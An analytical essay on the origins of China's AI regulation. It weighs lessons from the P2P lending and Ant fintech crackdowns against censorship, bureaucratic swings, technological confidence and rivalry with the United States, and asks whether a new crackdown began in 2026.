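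The similarity between the Manus and Ant cases is good evidence that Chinese officials will stop a major deal late, at considerable cost to the companies, when they think the stakes are high enough. But it does little to show that officials learned to do this from Ant, because the export rules closely resemble measures in trade law and US policy, and no known document connects them to finance.

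## How much of the AI regime came from finance

Trade law and American practice account for most of the 2026 export rules. The older parts of China's AI regime, which are registration, political testing and the quiet supervision of labs, have at least five competing explanations. More than one can be true, but they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When control should tighten | Who should lead | What the rules should look like |
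| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials learned from fintech | Early, while companies are small | One agency with clear responsibility | Controls on entry |
| The party controls online media | Soon after a technology affects what the public reads and sees | The CAC | Filings, content tests and labels |
| Agencies swing between extremes (Zhang) | Late and suddenly | Many agencies at once, after a signal from the top | Campaigns and heavy penalties, then relief |
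| Control follows strength (Singer and Sheehan) | When China feels technologically strong and the economy is healthy | The CAC in strict periods, agencies that promote growth in lenient ones | Rules that get stricter or looser with the times |
| China competes with the United States | After American restrictions or Chinese breakthroughs | The NDRC and the commerce ministry | Limits on what leaves the country, leniency at home |

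### Lessons from the online lenders

By the time the CAC wrote its algorithm rules, P2P investors had lost hundreds of billions of yuan and financial regulators were restructuring Ant. Any official facing a new technology had good reason to want a list of the companies involved and a way to stop them before they became too big to shut down.

王's *P2P给我们带来了哪些教训*, a Chinese opinion piece written just after the last P2P lending platform closed, lists three failures by regulators. First, the full set of rules was in place by August 2017, but local authorities were slow to fill in the details and kept extending the clean-up. Second, platforms worked nationwide and across several kinds of finance, while regulators were organized by place and by sector. Third, regulators' tools were weak, so platform owners made a real effort only when they faced criminal punishment.

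盛 writes in *P2P暴雷之根本在于信息中介和信用中介的混淆* that anyone could register a P2P lending platform as an ordinary company with one yuan. Financial regulators left the platforms alone because the platforms had no financial licence, and local governments did the same because the platforms were doing financial business.

The generative AI filing system avoids most of these mistakes. It began less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The national CAC makes the final decision, and it can stop an app from adding new users or get it removed from stores. Officials trying to apply 王's lessons might have designed a very similar system.

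The older algorithm registry, however, came late. ByteDance created the news app Toutiao in 2012, but companies did not have to file their recommendation algorithms until 2022, when hundreds of millions of people used them every day. The CAC could move quickly on chatbots largely because it already had a registry to put them in. The CAC had also used app stores against Toutiao in April 2018, before the lenders' filing had visibly failed.

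Few people have explicitly said that the AI rules drew on fintech, and no known statement comes from an official or a drafter. Most of the lessons people have drawn from fintech are about finance. TechNode's *The P2P lending fiasco that made regulators fear Ant* (2020) argues that regulators treated Ant strictly probably because they feared letting finance outgrow its supervisors again. Caixin's editorial *P2P Lending Might Have Disappeared* (2020) calls the lenders' closure an opportunity to reform financial supervision. finews.asia's *China Should Boost AI Regulation in Finance* reports that observers cited the P2P failure as a warning about financial companies' use of AI.

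Xu Feng's 2019 law article on "black box" algorithms, *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制*, comes closest to connecting financial regulation with AI regulation. Xu uses robo-advisers as the main example and hopes the analysis will help with other uses of AI. Xu argues that algorithms should be kept secret by default, with disclosure as the exception. Transparency would mean a brief description of an algorithm's logic, type, function, designers, risks and major changes, and Xu lists algorithm filing among the additional tools.

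Less than three years later, the CAC published its first registry entries, each about a page of short answers. They look a lot like what Xu proposed. Xu's article shows that lawyers who studied finance were already discussing algorithm filing, but the resemblance doesn't show that anyone at the CAC had read it.

Ideas about regulating finance had themselves come partly from abroad. In *中美智能投顾现状及未来发展*, a Tsinghua University report, Xun and Liu (2018) used American experience to argue that regulators should evaluate robo-advisers' algorithms more thoroughly.

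Scholars who discuss the timing of AI regulation tend to base their arguments on AI itself. Xue (2025) argues in *AI Governance Isn't Anti-Innovation; Global Cooperation Must Return* that people who think it is too early to regulate underestimate the risks to society. Jiang (2025), in *分布式AI治理*, complains that regulators understand particular uses of AI far less than companies do and take too long to write rules. Critics of P2P regulation made similar complaints, but Jiang's remedy is almost the opposite of early registration. Jiang proposes that groups of companies voluntarily follow shared rules while the state concentrates on serious problems of safety, ethics and values.

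Officials rarely explain where their ideas come from, so their silence about fintech is weak evidence that it didn't influence the AI rules. A bigger problem for the claim that it did is that fintech offered two conflicting lessons, to regulate early and to avoid another expensive crackdown. Strict AI rules would fit the first lesson and lenient rules the second, so almost any AI policy will seem to confirm the claim unless its supporters specify which lesson officials drew.

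### Control of online media

The CAC had reasons to distrust algorithms that did not come from finance. Sheehan's account starts with the party's wish to decide which news stories people see. In September 2017, the website of People's Daily published three articles on consecutive days attacking recommendation algorithms. One said they trapped readers in an "information cocoon". Over the next six years, the CAC extended its test of influence on public opinion from news services to forums, algorithms and chatbots.

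This explanation fits the lead agency and most of the rules. The seven agencies that signed the 2023 generative AI measures included the education ministry and the broadcasting regulator, but no financial regulator. Zhang has a different theory of Chinese regulation, but also considers the fear of losing control over public discourse the major driver of the government's AI rules.

Regulators published draft rules on the online marketing of financial products on December 31, 2021, the day the CAC and three other agencies signed the algorithm rules. Both sets of rules cover what platforms show their users. But when eight agencies issued the final marketing rules in April 2026, the PBOC was listed first and the CAC seventh, according to Han Kun. The central bank evidently still leads when the subject is finance. It signed none of the main AI rules, which suggests that they did not grow out of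 financial supervision.

Censorship does not explain everything in those rules. For example, a censor has no obvious reason to include a provision on rest for delivery riders. Sheehan attributes that provision to public anger, to which the CAC is unusually sensitive because it monitors online discussion. Censorship also does not explain why the CAC relaxed its draft in 2023, or why DeepSeek's engineers need permission to travel.

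### Zhang's theory of swings

Angela Huyue Zhang attributes the alternation between tolerance and crackdown to how China's bureaucracy works. In *How China Regulates Tech*, an interview with Tech Policy Press, she describes her "dynamic pyramid" model, whose three features are hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

Zhang explains in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that regulators often tolerate a problem at first and act only when it is serious and expensive to fix, because information moves inefficiently through the rigid hierarchy. Each agency also pursues its own mission or avoids awkward questions. For over a decade, the commerce ministry and other authorities avoided examining mergers that involved companies with a VIE structure, because its legality was uncertain. Alibaba and Tencent could therefore buy other companies with little oversight.

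Once the leadership shows its displeasure, the agencies all move together. Zhang's essay in Project Syndicate describes how this happened with Ant. A few days after Jack Ma's speech, a newspaper affiliated with the PBOC published three commentaries against Ant's business model. Officials who had supported Ant fell silent. The antitrust authority had been unsure whether to put innovation or regulation first, and the leadership's reaction gave it permission to act against Alibaba.

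Once every agency is trying to look tough, none has much reason to worry about the combined effect on the economy. The resulting damage pushes leaders back towards tolerance. Online lending went through a similar swing but did not recover. Li's *Consequences of China's 2018 Online Lending Regulation and the Promise of PolicyTech* describes an unexpected change from an "all-in" policy to an "all-shutdown" one.

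Zhang places AI in the tolerant part of the cycle. She argues that the recent AI laws do little to protect the public. Beijing uses them mainly to signal its support for the industry to companies, investors and local governments, and to coordinate what they do. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little interest in restraining them. And harms such as job losses and discrimination had not yet become an immediate threat to political stability.

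*家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (Ling and Ma, 2025) also describes China's approach as relatively supportive. It groups it with Britain's, between the European Union's paternalism and the "night-watchman" approach of the United States.

"Lenient" needs some qualification, since Zhang also describes the security assessment before launch as a licensing requirement that no other country had. Labs had to pass a demanding test of political content but faced few obligations on other risks.

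Her theory explains the Manus case well, since several agencies stepped in together only when reversing course was costly for everyone.

The fintech experience explains the rules on chatbots and AI companions less well. Officials were testing chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the 2026 companion rules as the first of their kind in the world. The best-known harms from companions had happened in the United States. In both cases, regulators acted before China had a crisis of its own. One likely reason is that the party watches online speech much more closely than it watched consumer lending, so its leaders learn of problems there sooner.

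Zhang warned that lax AI rules could "sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow". This part of her theory is hard to disprove, because a year without a crackdown can always be interpreted as a lull before the next one.

### Strength, weakness and control

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, offer a theory with more specific triggers. When China feels technologically behind, it uses technology to produce growth and leaves companies fairly free. When it feels strong, it reasserts control. A weak economy pushes policy towards leniency. They divide the years since 2017 into four eras:

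| Era | Lead agency for AI | Economy | Position in AI | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Science ministry | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | CAC | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Confident, with a lead in facial recognition | Algorithm and deep synthesis rules |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | CAC and NDRC | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Behind after ChatGPT | Softer generative AI rules |
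| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Not yet clear | Weak | Near the front after DeepSeek's R1 | Uncertain |

The theory fits 2023 best, when the CAC replaced its strict draft with much milder measures. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, also sees an abrupt turn towards innovation between the two texts. The theory predicts the final rules better than the draft, which was strict even though the economy was already weak when the CAC published it.

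Explaining China's regulation by a single national mood works badly outside AI. In the "Go-Go" years, when Beijing left most of AI alone, it tightened control of finance and news for separate reasons. Regulators were closing online lenders, the CAC had Toutiao removed from app stores, and in 2017 the party congress made reducing financial risk a top economic priority.

Singer and Sheehan also argue that 2025 was the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and economic growth moved in opposite directions. But the first era they describe looks like an earlier mismatch, because the economy was growing steadily while China saw itself as catching up in AI. Beijing chose leniency then, which suggests that technological position mattered more than growth.

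If that still holds, control should have tightened after DeepSeek's success despite the weak economy. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of this in the labeling rules and the supervision of DeepSeek. But they did not predict how far it would go, because China also needed investment. In the first quarter of 2025, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was down by almost half from a year earlier.

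### Rivalry with the United States

American pressure had also influenced the fintech case, by encouraging leniency. The securities regulator reportedly approved Ant's listing quickly to support confidence in the stock market as relations with Washington worsened. According to Zhang, Ant's plan to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong was also meant to counter American threats to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges. Regulators stopped Ant because of a domestic danger, that Chinese banks would lose money.

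Because of the rivalry, China wants its AI companies to catch up, which gives it a reason to spare them costly rules. Zhang thinks American limits on chip exports made the government less willing to regulate strictly. But the rivalry also gives China a reason to watch its best people and technology closely, because it wants to keep them. Singer and Sheehan write that authorities in Zhejiang reportedly told headhunters to stop trying to recruit DeepSeek's staff.

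This combination describes policy since 2025 well. The travel limits and investor checks came soon after R1's release. The NDRC stopped the Manus sale and the commerce ministry led work on the export list, and neither agency is mainly a censor or a financial regulator.

Rivalry and technological confidence would both lead China to tighten control after R1, but over different things. A government that had simply become more confident could have gone back to stricter rules for products at home, as it did in 2021. China did add rules on labels and companions, but the 2025 technical standard dropped two restrictions on the data and models companies could use, and the CAC has completed more filings each year. The biggest changes concern people, ownership and technology that might leave the country, which fits rivalry better.

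Chinese commentators discuss this motive openly but say almost nothing about fintech. In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a commentary on who controls AI governance, Zhang Xin accuses some Western countries of imposing technology blockades and trying to use AI to hold back other nations' development.

Rivalry with the United States can't explain the earliest rules, however, because the CAC finished its algorithm rules nine months before the American chip restrictions of October 2022. It also doesn't explain why Chinese chatbots refuse questions about Tiananmen.

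### The registry's several parents

Registration, content control and informal supervision may have different origins. Registration has the most complicated history. Wang counted hundreds of Chinese laws and regulations that mention filing, and Sheehan notes that the state keeps records of construction projects, published books and the colors of cars.

The earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found dates from 2016. A student had died after a bogus medical treatment found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. At a forum on the case, the legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that without a registry, nobody could tell whether Baidu had manipulated its search results for money. Liu was concerned about commercial fraud, which is closer to a financial regulator's concerns than to a censor's.

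Another possible source for China's algorithm registry is New York City. While the CAC was consulting experts on its algorithm rules, one of them pointed to the city's new directory of the algorithms its agencies used. Public entries in both briefly describe what each algorithm does and how it works. But the Chinese government uses its registry to monitor companies, whereas New York's directory lets citizens monitor their government.

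Finance may also have contributed to the registry through Article 23 on robo-advisers and Xu's article, but the CAC had so many other sources to draw on that it would very likely have built the registry without finance. Wang and colleagues treat financial AI as a model of adaptive regulation that grew from local experiments into national standards. That is evidence of finance's influence on particular industries, but only weak evidence about the origin of a general registry.

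A shared legal limit also explains better than copying why filings came to work as licences in both finance and AI. Neither the banking regulator nor the CAC could create a licence by ministry rule, so each could easily have arrived at the same solution on its own. Liu describes the aim of algorithm filing as "agile governance", a balance between safety and innovation that would be harder to adjust under a formal licence.

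### Where content control and quiet supervision came from

Almost none of the content control in China's AI rules came from finance. The forbidden topics, keyword lists and filters come from the censorship of websites and social media. The concessions of 2023 left the forbidden topics in place. Companies also pushed for changes in the technical standard. ChinAI notes that one draft required developers to keep a blacklist of data sources, and that later drafts dropped this requirement.

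Informal supervision is harder to trace to finance. The CAC, which regulates the internet, was summoning managers for talks years before the Ant case, so the practice was not specific to finance. Stock listings are where officials are most likely to have applied their experience from finance, because the same securities regulator dealt with Ant and the AI labs.

Companies may have carried over even more from the fintech crackdown. According to Zhang, officials told companies including Tencent and Ant in February 2023 to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. Financial regulators had already summoned both companies and would fine them months later. Their managers had strong reason to obey an instruction that had no formal legal status. Their experience of fintech supervision probably made AI supervision easier, even if the officials who gave the instruction had never worked on finance. Nobody can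 measure this effect because no comparable companies escaped the crackdown.

The purposes of informal supervision have changed more than the methods, from limiting financial risk to keeping technology in China.

### Has a new crackdown begun?

By June 2026, Chinese regulators had rattled investors by once again summoning companies, opening high-profile investigations and naming offenders in public. They had kept a lower profile since the 2021 crackdown. They made at least four regulatory announcements on one Thursday that month, according to *‘Not a crackdown’* (Chen, 2026).

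Both theories of Chinese cycles give some reason to expect another crackdown. AI companies had regained their technological lead over most of the world, and Singer and Sheehan argue that such a lead makes Beijing more willing to control them. Several agencies were acting in public at once, as they had after Ma's speech. The Manus prohibition in April and the end of companion features in July showed that companies could still lose a deal or a product at short notice.

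Some analysts disagree. Zhu Tian, an economist at the China Europe International Business School, told Chen, "It's not a crackdown," but accepted that memories of 2021 made people nervous. On this view, regulators were mainly acting against monopolies and price wars to protect market order, but were also resuming normal enforcement after several years of restraint and applying the law to both state and private companies.

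Developments in AI later that year mostly support Zhu. Between June and October, DeepSeek's valuation rose by about three quarters, and new money accounted for less than half of the increase. Ant's valuation, by contrast, collapsed after regulators stopped it. The comparison is imperfect because some of DeepSeek's new money came from the state, but private companies also invested. In October, officials issued guidance against excess investment in AI. Regulators need such guidance when investors are too eager, whereas the last crackdown left investors reluctant.

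New rules have also come with concessions. The draft export list would exempt online access and provide automatic licences for open models. In September a national standards committee released the third version of its AI safety framework. An editorial in the Caixin weekly describes it as a move from managing model output to managing AI agents throughout their life cycle. The editorial also calls for rules that leave developers room to make mistakes. The framework could add a lot of compliance work, but it is technical guidance that companies can read and prepare for, unlike the sudden campaigns of 2021.

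Zhang's mechanism also requires a signal from the top leadership that turns the whole bureaucracy against an industry. No such signal against AI companies is known. The leadership wants more AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, so an official who damaged a leading lab would be working against that goal.

The engineers have less reason to feel reassured, because the reported limits on their travel have kept tightening since early 2025.
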